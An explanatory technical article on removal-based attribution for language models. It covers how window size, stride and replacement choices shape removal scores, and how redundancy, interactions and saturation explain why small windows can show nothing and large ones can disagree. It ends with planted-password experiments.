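# Choosing how much text to remove when explaining a language model's output

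## How removing text is used to explain a model's output

Removal-based explanation methods estimate which parts of an input a machine learning model relied on. The user deletes or covers part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the missing part mattered. A language model's input is a prompt, which may contain a question, instructions or several long documents. People use removal to find which document an answer came from or which instruction caused a mistake. Leap, the research company behind an open-source removal library called PIZZA, describes a case in which GPT-3.5 failed a puzzle about what a newcomer would expect to find in a mislabelled box. The closing request to answer in one word scored higher than the contents of the box, and changing that request improved the answer.

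The user first has to decide how much text to remove at once. Different amounts can give different explanations of the same answer.

### Tokens, probabilities and the removal effect

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about four characters of English, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

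The same probabilities also give a score for a response that already exists. Call the prompt x and the response y, with tokens y1 to yT. The log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4 and its log-probability is about −0.92. Scoring doesn't generate any new text, so it involves no randomness.

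Now take a set S of prompt tokens. Its removal effect is the score with the full prompt minus the score without S:

D(S) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without S)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies this formula to sentences and paragraphs, removing one at a time and keeping all the others. This is called leave-one-out.

A positive D means that the response was more probable with S in the prompt, and a negative D means that it was less probable. Because the scale is logarithmic, a D of 0.69 means twice as probable and a D of 2.3 means ten times as probable.

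A removal effect of zero is harder to interpret. The text may have been irrelevant, another part of the prompt may have carried the same information (redundancy), or the model may have learned the fact in training and not needed the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adopts the last explanation as a rule. It calculates each piece of context's share of the total positive removal effect, and labels any piece with less than an equal share as covered mainly by the model's training. The rule is convenient, but it could wrongly give that label to a fact that the prompt states twice.

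The formula also holds the response fixed, so when the model scores the tenth token of a response, its input still includes the first nine. If a response names a city in its first line and again in its last, the second mention is easy to predict from the first, no matter what was removed from the prompt. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that on 120 factual questions, a gradient-based method gave 29% of the credit for the next token to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. Nguyen also distinguishes scoring the original response again from generating a new one. A removal can change one of these measurements much more than the other.

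### The choices behind every removal score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score for each feature. Leave-one-out has the simplest scoring, since it reports each D unchanged. Other methods average over many combinations of removals.

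With text, the user must also decide where one feature stops and the next begins. One option is to remove a window, which is a contiguous run of w tokens. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves between removals. Windows are adjacent if the stride equals w and overlap if it is smaller. The other option is to remove meaningful or grammatical units, such as words or sentences. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue for such units in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, with the example of a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Altering only the token "Palm" leaves a city that does not exist. Their software therefore lets the user define phrases or sentences as features and group related ones, such as a city and its state, so that they are removed together.

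The user must also choose whether to close the gap, put a neutral mask in it, or fill it with other text. Miglani and colleagues replace Palm Coast with Seattle, so the score compares one city with another, whereas deletion would compare a city with no city. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token that could stand in the position, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt.

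How text is removed can reverse a conclusion about an explanation. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random ones. The widest gap they found was for a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tokens chosen using the model's attention weights beat random tokens 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Changing the removal method moved five of 28 such comparisons over their threshold for positive evidence.

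Finally, methods differ in how they measure the change in output. Log-probability is the most sensitive measure, but it requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which commercial providers may not offer. An alternative is to let the model write a new response and compare its meaning with that of the original. PIZZA can do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a classifier to test whether the new text implies the original sentence. The same study reports that removing text had a limited effect under every explanation method it compared, because a model can still write something plausible from memory.

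The user can also draw many responses and count how often a behaviour occurs, such as a refusal, though each count will have some sampling noise. In a similar test, Shilpika and colleagues replaced each prompt token with likely alternatives and counted how often the original response came back word for word. It came back less often when the replaced token had a large attribution score, but the test covered only seven prompts and models of under two billion parameters.

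### One prompt at two window sizes

For example, a model might respond to the prompt "Mia moved to Rome. She lives in" with "Rome". If each word and the full stop count as one token each, the prompt has eight tokens. Every setting requires one model call for the full prompt and one for each window.

| Setting | Windows removed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, stride 1 | "Mia", "moved", "to", "Rome", ".", "She", "lives", "in" | 8 + 1 = 9 |
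| w = 4, stride 4 | "Mia moved to Rome", ". She lives in" | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| w = 4, stride 1 | "Mia moved to Rome", "moved to Rome.", "to Rome. She", "Rome. She lives", ". She lives in" | 5 + 1 = 6 |

At w = 1, the token "Rome" should stand out, since nothing else in the prompt names the city. At w = 4 with a stride of 4, both windows would probably show a large effect, and their scores might be similar, but for unrelated reasons. Removing the first window takes away the fact that Mia moved to Rome. Removing the second leaves only "Mia moved to Rome", and another "Rome" is unlikely to follow those words. With a stride of 1, four of the five windows contain "Rome", so four high scores in a row would all reflect the same finding.

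A prompt of n tokens has (n − w)/stride + 1 windows when the stride divides n − w evenly. Otherwise, the user has to add a shorter window at the end or leave the last few tokens untested. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 2,001 calls at w = 1. At w = 50, it takes 41 calls with side-by-side windows and 197 with a stride of 10.

These counts are a weaker argument for large windows than they used to be, at least for models whose internals are open to the user. Liu and colleagues point out that the text before the removed piece is the same in every call, so storing the model's intermediate results for that text saves about half the computation. Together with other shortcuts, such as scoring with a smaller model of the same family, this made their system more than 300 times faster in some settings. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate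 the score for every single-token removal with a number of calls that does not grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, they need on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls, and they prove that no algorithm of the same general kind can do better. The guarantee depends on a stability condition, under which the complicated joint effects of suppressing many tokens fade quickly. Their experiments on a model with one billion parameters were consistent with this condition. The technique works for any division of the prompt into separate pieces, so it would also work for side-by-side windows.

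### From image patches to prompts

The sliding window came to text from computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now called occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

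Stride and replacement were already part of the method. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square by a fixed step. It also mentions a later variant that fills the square with random pixels, because plain grey may itself look like a feature.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat but praised an actor's performance.

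Li and colleagues also saw that removing single words would not capture the effect of phrases and sentences, so they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the classifier's decision. Trying every combination is infeasible, so they trained a second model to choose the words and rewarded it partly for treating neighbouring words alike. The question of how much text to remove therefore arose from the start, although here the search set the amount separately for each input.

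Classifiers of that period assigned a short text one of a few labels. Today's language models write long responses to prompts that can be many pages long, so people now remove larger pieces of text, including sentences, paragraphs and whole documents.

### Checking an explanation

A removal score is a measurement, but the explanation built from it is a claim about what drives the model. Faithfulness is how accurate that claim is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Finally, they point out that every heat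 map of important words relies on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Interactions between the parts break that assumption and cause much of the difficulty in choosing a window size.

The usual test of an explanation is the deletion curve. The tester removes pieces in order of claimed importance, most important first, and plots the model's score after each removal. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced this form of the test for images. A sharp early drop, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a good explanation. Suppose two explanations rank the sentences of a prompt differently. The probability of the response falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first removal under one ranking, but stays near 0.9 until the fifth under the other. The first ranking is better because it put a sentence the response depended on at the top.

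*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies the test to language models by deleting whole sentences, and its own method performed better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets. But producing such a curve also requires choosing how much text to delete at a time, and deleting whole sentences cannot show whether an explanation identified the right word within a sentence.

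A drop in the score is also hard to interpret on its own, because the score tends to fall when enough text is removed, whichever text it is. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 English test configurations that used deletion, the explanation did worse than random tokens.

### The two patterns and what would count as a signal

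Two patterns make it difficult to choose the window size w. When w is small, the effect D is often close to zero for almost every window, even though the whole prompt clearly determines the response. When w is large, D is often far from zero, but neighbouring chunks get effects of very different size or opposite sign, and moving the boundaries by a few tokens changes which chunk looks important. No published study of a language model appears to have slid a token window over the same prompts at sizes from small to large and reported both patterns. The evidence comes from several kinds of experiment, each covering part of the range.

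A nonzero D is not enough to make a result informative. Removing a window should have a larger effect than removing the same number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The effect should also persist under small changes that ought not to matter, such as shifting the window's boundaries or filling the gap differently. A window that passes both checks may still be too wide to be useful, since learning that an answer depended on some part of a 500-token passage doesn't show which part. The size to look for is the smallest at which the effects clearly exceed those of removing the same number of tokens elsewhere and stay in roughly the same order when the user repeats the measurement with shifted windows.

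## Why small windows can show nothing and large windows can disagree

Removing a small window may have no effect because the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt. Removing a large window can take out both supporting and opposing statements, so the window's score depends on which statements it contains. Both patterns follow from one identity that holds for any model and any way of removing text.

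### The score as a sum of interactions

We divide the prompt into n pieces and call the full set N. For any set K of pieces, v(K) is the model's score for the original response when the prompt contains only K. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), every removal-based explanation uses a function of this kind, which takes a set of pieces and returns a number.

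The score splits into terms m(T), one for each subset T of the pieces. For a single piece, the term is the change in score when that piece is the only one in the prompt:

m(A) = v(A) − v(∅)

Here v(∅) is the score with every piece removed. For a pair, the term is whatever the two pieces add beyond their separate terms:

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(∅) − m(A) − m(B)

Larger subsets follow the same rule. Take the score with only those pieces present, then subtract v(∅) and the terms for all the smaller subsets inside. Mathematicians call this the Möbius decomposition, and game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends. Because each term is a remainder, adding the terms back together recovers the score exactly, as Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, show:

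v(K) = v(∅) + Σ m(T), over every non-empty T contained in K

A term drops out of this sum as soon as one of its pieces is missing. Removing S therefore loses every term that involves any piece of S, and the removal effect is the total of the lost terms:

D(S) = v(N) − v(N without S) = Σ m(T), over every T that overlaps S

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derives this result for image patches. A prompt of eight tokens has 255 terms. Removing one token eliminates 128 of them, and removing four eliminates 240. Many of these terms may be close to zero, but a score at any window size is a sum over many possible combinations of tokens.

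For a prompt of just two pieces, the identity gives:

D(AB) = D(A) + D(B) − m(AB)

If m(AB) is negative, the pieces are at least partly redundant, and removing both has a larger effect than the two separate removals combined. If m(AB) is positive, the pieces depend on each other, and adding up the separate removals counts their shared effect twice. Deng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises study rooms. A book adds 3 to its output, and a book, desk and lamp together add another 2. Removing the book lowers the output by 5, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2 each. These reductions add up to 9, although the whole output is 5.

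A clue that needs several words to work should stand out even when the user removes one word at a time. Small windows miss strong evidence when the text contains redundant copies of it. Evidence can also be spread thinly across the text. If each of 100 tokens contributes 0.05, no single token looks important, but the total is 5. The removal effect then grows in proportion to the window size w. With redundant evidence, the effect stays near zero until the window covers every copy, then jumps.

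### A fact stated twice and a contradiction

Suppose a user asks when a meeting is, and the model responds that it is on Tuesday. The prompt has three pieces, in this order:

- C, an old email that gives the day as Thursday
- A, a newer email that gives it as Tuesday
- B, a calendar entry that also gives it as Tuesday

Either A or B raises the score by 4, which makes the response about 55 times as probable. Having both raises the score no more than having one. C lowers the score by 3, whichever other pieces are present. The non-zero terms are m(A) = 4, m(B) = 4, m(AB) = −4 and m(C) = −3.

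| Pieces removed | Terms lost | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| C | −3 | −3 |
| A | 4 − 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 − 4 | 0 |
| C and A | −3 + 4 − 4 | −3 |
| A and B | 4 + 4 − 4 | +4 |
| C, A and B | −3 + 4 + 4 − 4 | +1 |

Piece A is in windows that score 0, −3, +4 and +1, and all four scores are correct. With one piece per window, only C has a non-zero score, so the user sees the evidence against the response and none of the evidence for it. With two pieces per window and a stride of one piece, neighbouring windows score −3 and +4, even though both contain A.

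With side-by-side windows, the scores depend on where the first window starts. If the first window covers C and A, it scores −3, and B alone scores 0. Moving the boundary back by one piece leaves C alone at −3 and puts A and B together at +4. Removing all three pieces gives +1, because the support and the opposition mostly cancel. If C scored −4, the largest window would also score 0.

Every window size can also miss an effect because of the order of the pieces. If the old email (C) sat between the two statements of the right day (A and B), any window containing both A and B would also contain C. The possible scores would then be 0, −3 and +1, without the +4. To find the +4, the user would have to remove A and B while leaving the text between them in place.

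### What a zero means when a fact is repeated

A zero for A correctly shows that the score would not change if A alone were missing. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) separate this from whether the response depends on the fact, which requires removing every copy to test, and from which copy the model used. Removal cannot show which copy the model used, because masking A, B or both gives the same results whether the model used the copy in the email or the one in the calendar.

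The problem predates language models and also affects methods that don't remove anything. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so methods that look at small changes in the inputs fail too. Liaw and colleagues estimate the effects of removing single tokens with less computation, but this doesn't help when the true effect is zero.

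A fact that the model learned in training raises v(∅), which leaves less for any piece of the prompt to add. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removing text can reveal where a claim came from, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751, which is better but still far from reliable. The paper attributes these results to redundancy, since the model can produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory.

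Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, regard a low score for repeated text as desirable. They imagine someone asking the way to a café. One person says to turn left, another repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. The asker turns left. An explanation that credits all three people is wrong, and they want to credit the first person and give the second almost no credit. They propose scoring each piece of text by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides.

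That score does not give the result the story requires. The paper proves that two exact duplicates both get zero, so nobody would get credit for the left turn. It also states that adding a redundant piece leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged. This conflicts with the proof, because adding an exact copy of a useful piece lowers that piece's score to zero. A score of this kind is useful for finding text that could be cut from a prompt, but cutting everything that scores zero would remove both copies and lose the fact.

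### What Shapley values average away

Shapley values are a compromise. The Shapley value of a piece is the average change in the score when that piece is added, taken over every order in which the pieces can be added one at a time to an empty prompt. Three pieces can be added in six orders. In three of them A comes before B and adds 4, and in the other three it comes after B and adds nothing, so its average is 2. B also gets 2. C always lowers the score by 3, so it gets −3. Deng and colleagues show that this is equivalent to dividing each interaction term equally among its pieces, which for A gives 4 − 4/2 = 2.

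The three values add up to +1, the effect of removing everything. The single removals add up to −3, which has the wrong sign.

*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a post about the reasoning that GPT-4 writes out before an answer, uses Shapley values to account for redundancy. The post suggests that a model may take a vote among several places in its context, so that changing one place has little effect even though the model uses all of them. With three such places, each would get a third of the credit. Shapley values average over the orders in which pieces of text can be added, but the pieces can keep their places in the text throughout. This addresses a reader's objection that the method adds pieces in any order, whereas order matters in language.

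The more serious drawback is that different situations can produce the same values. Suppose A and B were unrelated facts that each added 2. Their Shapley values would again be 2 and 2, but removing A would now cause a drop of 2 instead of no change. A user who sees only the values cannot tell two independent reasons from one reason stated twice. Further processing can hide more information. The post on GPT-4 sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the meeting example, that would give A and B half the credit each and remove the old email's negative value.

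Exact Shapley values also require scoring every subset of pieces, which takes 8 model calls for three pieces and more than a million for 20. Sampling random orders requires fewer calls. Similarly, *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences, then fits a linear model that gives each sentence one weight. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 removals were enough. The paper reports that linear models are often quite faithful, which suggests that interactions between sentences are often modest.

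But a good linear fit does not rule out redundancy. An ordinary linear fit to all eight subsets in the meeting example gives weights of 2, 2 and −3, the same as the Shapley values. It accounts for 81% of the variation in the scores, even though A and B are completely redundant.

### Where the boundaries fall

So far the windows have covered whole pieces, but a window of w tokens can start in the middle of a statement. Suppose the response depends on a cue, a run of L tokens, and side-by-side windows start at a random offset. A boundary falls every w tokens, and L − 1 positions would cut the cue. If w is at least L, the chance that no boundary cuts it is

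(w − L + 1)/w

The chance that a window contains all of a six-token cue is 3/8 at w = 8 and 27/32 at w = 32. A window slightly longer than the cue is therefore more likely to split it than to contain it. Reducing the chance of a split to 10% requires w = 50, more than eight times the length of the cue.

If a cue is split between two windows and the model needs every word of it, removing either window has the full effect, so one cue looks like two. If either half is enough, removing one window at a time may have no effect. In "Tuesday 14 March", for example, a model could work out the day from the date if it knew the year, so removing "Tuesday" alone might have little effect.

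Moving the window one token at a time avoids the problem of a cue being split between windows, but makes its location less precise. If the window is w tokens long and the cue is L tokens long, w − L + 1 windows contain the whole cue, and together they cover 2w − L tokens.

| Window size w | Chance that side-by-side windows leave a six-token cue whole | Windows containing it at stride 1 | Tokens those windows span |
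|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3/8 | 3 | 10 |
| 16 | 11/16 | 11 | 26 |
| 32 | 27/32 | 27 | 58 |

If nothing else nearby affects the response, the user can still recover the cue by finding the tokens that all of these windows share, which are exactly the cue's six tokens. This works less well at w = 32, because a span of 58 tokens is more likely to include something else that affects the response.

A window must be much larger to remove every copy of a repeated fact. If two six-token statements of the fact have 300 tokens between them, the window must span at least 312 tokens to remove both. It also removes everything between them, including any statement that supports the opposite conclusion.

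Adjacent large windows would have somewhat different effects even if tokens did not interact. Suppose each token has an independent effect with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in effect between two adjacent windows of w tokens each then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2w), which is 0.14 at w = 1 and 1.4 at w = 100. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows why a gap between two large windows is weak evidence that either contains anything special.

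Overlapping windows provide a better test for interactions. Without interactions, sliding a window would change its score by the effect of the text that enters minus the effect of the text that leaves. In the meeting example, sliding from C and A to A and B would change the score by 0 − (−3) = 3. The score actually goes from −3 to +4, a change of 7. The extra 4 comes from the redundancy between A and B.

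### When the score has little room to move

When a model is confident, independent pieces of evidence can look redundant. A probability cannot go above 1, so once one piece of evidence has brought it close to 1, another can add almost nothing. This effect, called saturation, also occurs with log-probabilities, which cannot go above 0.

Log-odds have no such ceiling. For a probability p, they are log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. ContextCite predicts log-odds for this reason, and Ren and colleagues use them for classifiers. Suppose a one-token response has log-odds of −1 with no evidence, and two independent facts each add 4.

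| Facts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 0.999 | −0.001 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 |
| Neither | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |

Removing either fact lowers the log-odds by 4 and removing both lowers them by 8, so the facts do not interact on that score. Removing either lowers the log-probability by about 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 1.31, so on this score the two facts look almost entirely redundant, although neither repeats the other. Whether two facts interact therefore depends on the chosen score as well as on the text and the model.

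For a long response, converting the total probability to log-odds would do little about saturation, while converting each token's probability and adding the results would do more. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.99, every token is near the ceiling, but the total probability is only 0.37. Neither conversion would change the zeros for A and B in the meeting example, because the second statement adds nothing once the first is present.

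### What theory says about single-piece scores

The meeting example shows why one score per piece cannot predict the effect of every removal. Removing A or B alone has no effect, so both scores should be 0. Removing both causes a drop of 4, so the scores should add up to 4. Whatever scores the user chooses, the errors on these three predictions total at least 4.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves results of this kind for larger numbers of features. It considers models that express a prediction as a sum of scores and examines how far the sum must be from the truth, totalled over every possible set of features. One case is the product of d features, which equals 1 only if all of them are present. Another is the sum of two such products that share some features. For both, the paper proves a lower bound on the total error of single-feature scores and calculates it for 2 to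 20 features. The bound appears to grow exponentially, but this is a conjecture based on fitted curves.

The total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of sets that can be removed. In the fitted curve for the case where all features are necessary, each new feature multiplies the total error by about 1.94 and doubles the number of sets. The average error per removal therefore falls slightly with each one, from one third with two features to about 0.18 with 20. The theory establishes that single-feature scores must be wrong about some removals, but not that they become worse on average as prompts get longer.

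You et al. also prove that scores for groups of features can have zero error. They assume the function is a polynomial and allow one group for each combination of features that appears in it. For A and B, the groups would be A alone, B alone and the pair, with scores of 4, 4 and −4, which are the interaction terms again. The result therefore supports scoring combinations that match the model's interactions, but there is no particular reason to expect a fixed grid of larger windows to match them. You et al. similarly note that groups that don't match the interactions still produce errors, and that rigid patterns are unlikely to match.

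The experiments used groups that a network learned for each input. On the one language task, answering questions about passages, the learned groups gave an error rate of 36.6%, the same as the best of the simpler grouping methods and higher than the unrestricted model's 31.8%. The learned groups had a clearer advantage on images.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that feature scores that are complete and linear can be no better than guessing at, for example, whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Scores are complete if they add up to the total change in output, and linear if, in a model with no interactions between features, each feature's score depends on that feature alone. SHAP, a widely used method derived from Shapley values, has both properties.

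The theorem describes the worst case over a rich class of models. It assumes inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with enough discrete values. They also found results close to guessing in experiments on tables and images, but did not test text. The theorem does not cover leave-one-out scores because they are not complete. In the meeting example, they add up to −3 when the total is +1.

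They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times to answer it directly. For window sizes, this means measuring the effect of a specific removal instead of inferring it from an average. Someone who wants to know whether the response depends on the meeting day should remove both statements of it, since A's Shapley value of 2 does not show what removing both would do. Direct measurement still depends on choosing the right tokens to remove. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends removing tokens as the ground truth for checking other methods, but it also warns that some tokens matter together but not individually. Removing tokens one at a time would not reliably expose these.

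Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in a definite order. Their result concerns overall importance across retrained models, mostly for tabular data, so it does not apply directly to one prompt and one model. But their remedy of reporting interchangeable features as tied would also suit A and B.

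### What the algebra leaves open

The decomposition is exact for any function, so it cannot predict which interactions a particular model will have. Ren and colleagues argue that usually only a few are large. In tests of three language models on a question-answering dataset, the interactions involving many words were close to zero. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and current models may behave differently.

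The proof that large terms are rare has three conditions. Interactions must not involve more than a certain number of pieces, the model's average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must not collapse when part of the input is missing. The meeting example breaks the second condition. Its average score, measured from the empty prompt, falls from 2 with two pieces present to 1 with all three, because the old email is then always included.

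Repetition also makes the list of terms longer. If any one of k copies of a fact is enough, all 2^k − 1 combinations of the copies have non-zero terms, with alternating signs. For example, three copies of a fact worth 4 produce four terms of +4 and three of −4. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) avoids this by allowing "or" terms as well as "and" terms, so one term can represent all the copies. An "or" term behaves like an "and" term with present and missing pieces swapped, so its effect disappears only when all the copies are gone.

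The terms are also hard to estimate. The term for three pieces combines eight measured scores, so if each score had an independent error, the error in the term would be about 2.8 times as large as the error in a single score. *SPEX* (2025) therefore uses a different set of terms that does not amplify noise, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method to estimate interactions among about 1,000 features.

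Only measurement can show how often prompts repeat information, and the rate probably varies with the type of document. Yuan and colleagues found that a required fact was restated exactly outside the marked evidence for 19.5% of test questions about long documents. In a larger sample, the rate ranged from 4% for tutorial slides to 54% for financial reports.

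## Experiments in which the right answer is known

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain which text a response depended on, so an explanation can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can solve this by inserting the cause themselves. If they hide a made-up password in a long essay and the model repeats it, a good explanation has to point to the sentence containing the password. How well removing text works in these tests depends on whether researchers insert one cause, several copies of it, or a cause split into two parts.

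### Tennis balls and patch sizes

The most direct test of removal size used pictures. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide, with the ball 19 pixels across in one picture and 84 in the other. They ran occlusion on both pictures with square patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide, and mapped the change in the classifier's probability of "tennis ball".

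On the large ball, the three smallest patches produced blank maps. Even the 29-pixel patch covers only about 15% of that ball at a time, and the classifier could evidently recognise the ball from the rest. The same patch is already wider than the small ball, which is 19 pixels across. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball, because a 53-pixel patch overlaps the ball at 71 positions in each direction.

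Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers all labelled correctly. Maps made with the 29-pixel patch often differed substantially from maps made with the other four sizes. Changing the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical but still affected their localisation score, which measures how well a map picks out the main object. For a typical photograph, the standard deviation of that score was about 10% of its mean. Averages over the whole dataset were much steadier, so a method's average score can hide how much its individual explanations vary.

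Some of this carries over to text, though the 10% figure has no counterpart there. Removing a window much smaller than the cause may have no effect, removing a much larger one makes the cause look larger than it is, and the user doesn't know the size of the cause in advance. The one-pixel result is also a reason to check whether a small change in window size changes the conclusion, not just whether the scores look similar.

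Other parts of the result are specific to pictures. Any piece of a tennis ball looks like a tennis ball, so the pieces repeat the same information. Sentences often lack this redundancy, and deleting one name can remove the whole answer. The evidence in a picture of one ball is also in one place, whereas a document can repeat a fact many pages apart. Saturation may also have contributed to the blank maps, since they recorded changes in probability and the classifier gave at least one of the pictures a probability of 0.998.

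### One password in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, ran a similar test on language models. Their prompt has a system instruction, a long stretch of unrelated essays, and a question at the end. A sentence within the essays gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, an invented place that the model could not have learned about in training. The researchers first check that the model answers correctly. Each explanation method then scores every token in the prompt for its influence on the word "Yin".

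They scale the scores to add up to 1 and calculate the hit ratio:

hit ratio = (scores of the instruction, the secret message and the question) / (total score)

A perfect explanation would get 100%. An explanation that gave every token the same score would get 7.5% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, because about 75 of those tokens are relevant. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, with the message at various depths in the prompt.

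| Method | How it scores a token | Hit ratio at 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Input × gradient | Gradient multiplied by the token's embedding | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| TDD | Shifts in the model's predictions over its vocabulary | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| TokenSHAP | Deletes sampled sets of tokens and estimates Shapley values | 17.7% | 5.2% |
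| AtMan | Alters the model's attention to individual tokens | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | Combines attention weights in a way learned from removals | 21.2% | 6.6% |

A seventh method, attention rollout, follows attention from layer to layer. It appears in a chart but not in the tables of results.

Only TokenSHAP deletes text from the prompt. AtMan intervenes inside the model, and AT2 uses removals to learn how to interpret attention weights. These three methods did better than the other three in the table at every length on LLaMA-2-7B. But all of them score individual tokens, so the experiment can't show whether windows of 10 or 50 tokens would have done better.

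Zhang and colleagues tested 10,000-token prompts on two other models, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The best existing method had hit ratios of 5.6% and 5.0%, so it gave at least 94% of the total score to irrelevant text. Their method, which learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely, reached about 15% on both models.

### Why a low hit ratio can overstate the problem

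Explanations can be useful even when the misattribution rate is above 90%, because much of that rate comes from the length of the prompt. Suppose 72 tokens out of 10,000 are relevant, and each has a score ten times that of an irrelevant token. The relevant tokens would rank at the top, yet the hit ratio would be only about 7%, because the other 9,928 small scores add up to a large total.

On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio was 2.8 times what equal scoring would give at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. By this measure, the relevant text stood out more in the longer prompt, even though its share of the total fell.

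Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings contain useful information. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. When they deleted half the tokens using AtMan's scores, Qwen3-14B was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 45.5% when every token had the same score.

The hit ratio can also be too high. A method that gave its entire score to the question and none to the password would get 100%.

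Small scores on irrelevant tokens become a problem when a user adds up token scores to compare passages. In the example above, an irrelevant passage of 200 tokens would total 200, while a secret message of 15 tokens would total 150. Removing each passage whole and measuring the effect avoids this error but can introduce others.

This test is easier for small windows than ordinary text would be, because only one sentence contains the password and the model can't supply it from memory. Deleting "Yin" alone should therefore remove the answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar choice deliberately, keeping redundancy out of its main test. One reason it gives is that leave-one-out fails when every AI agent in a workflow has a clone, since removing one agent changes nothing. That choice is reasonable for its research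 question, but we can learn little from such tests about removal when evidence is repeated.

Zhang and colleagues also planted three messages with different passwords, and the model tended to choose the first password. When they increased the model's attention to the second message, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to 40% and the answer switched. They used this experiment to develop their own method but did not score the existing methods on it, so the design is still untested as a way to evaluate methods on contradictory evidence.

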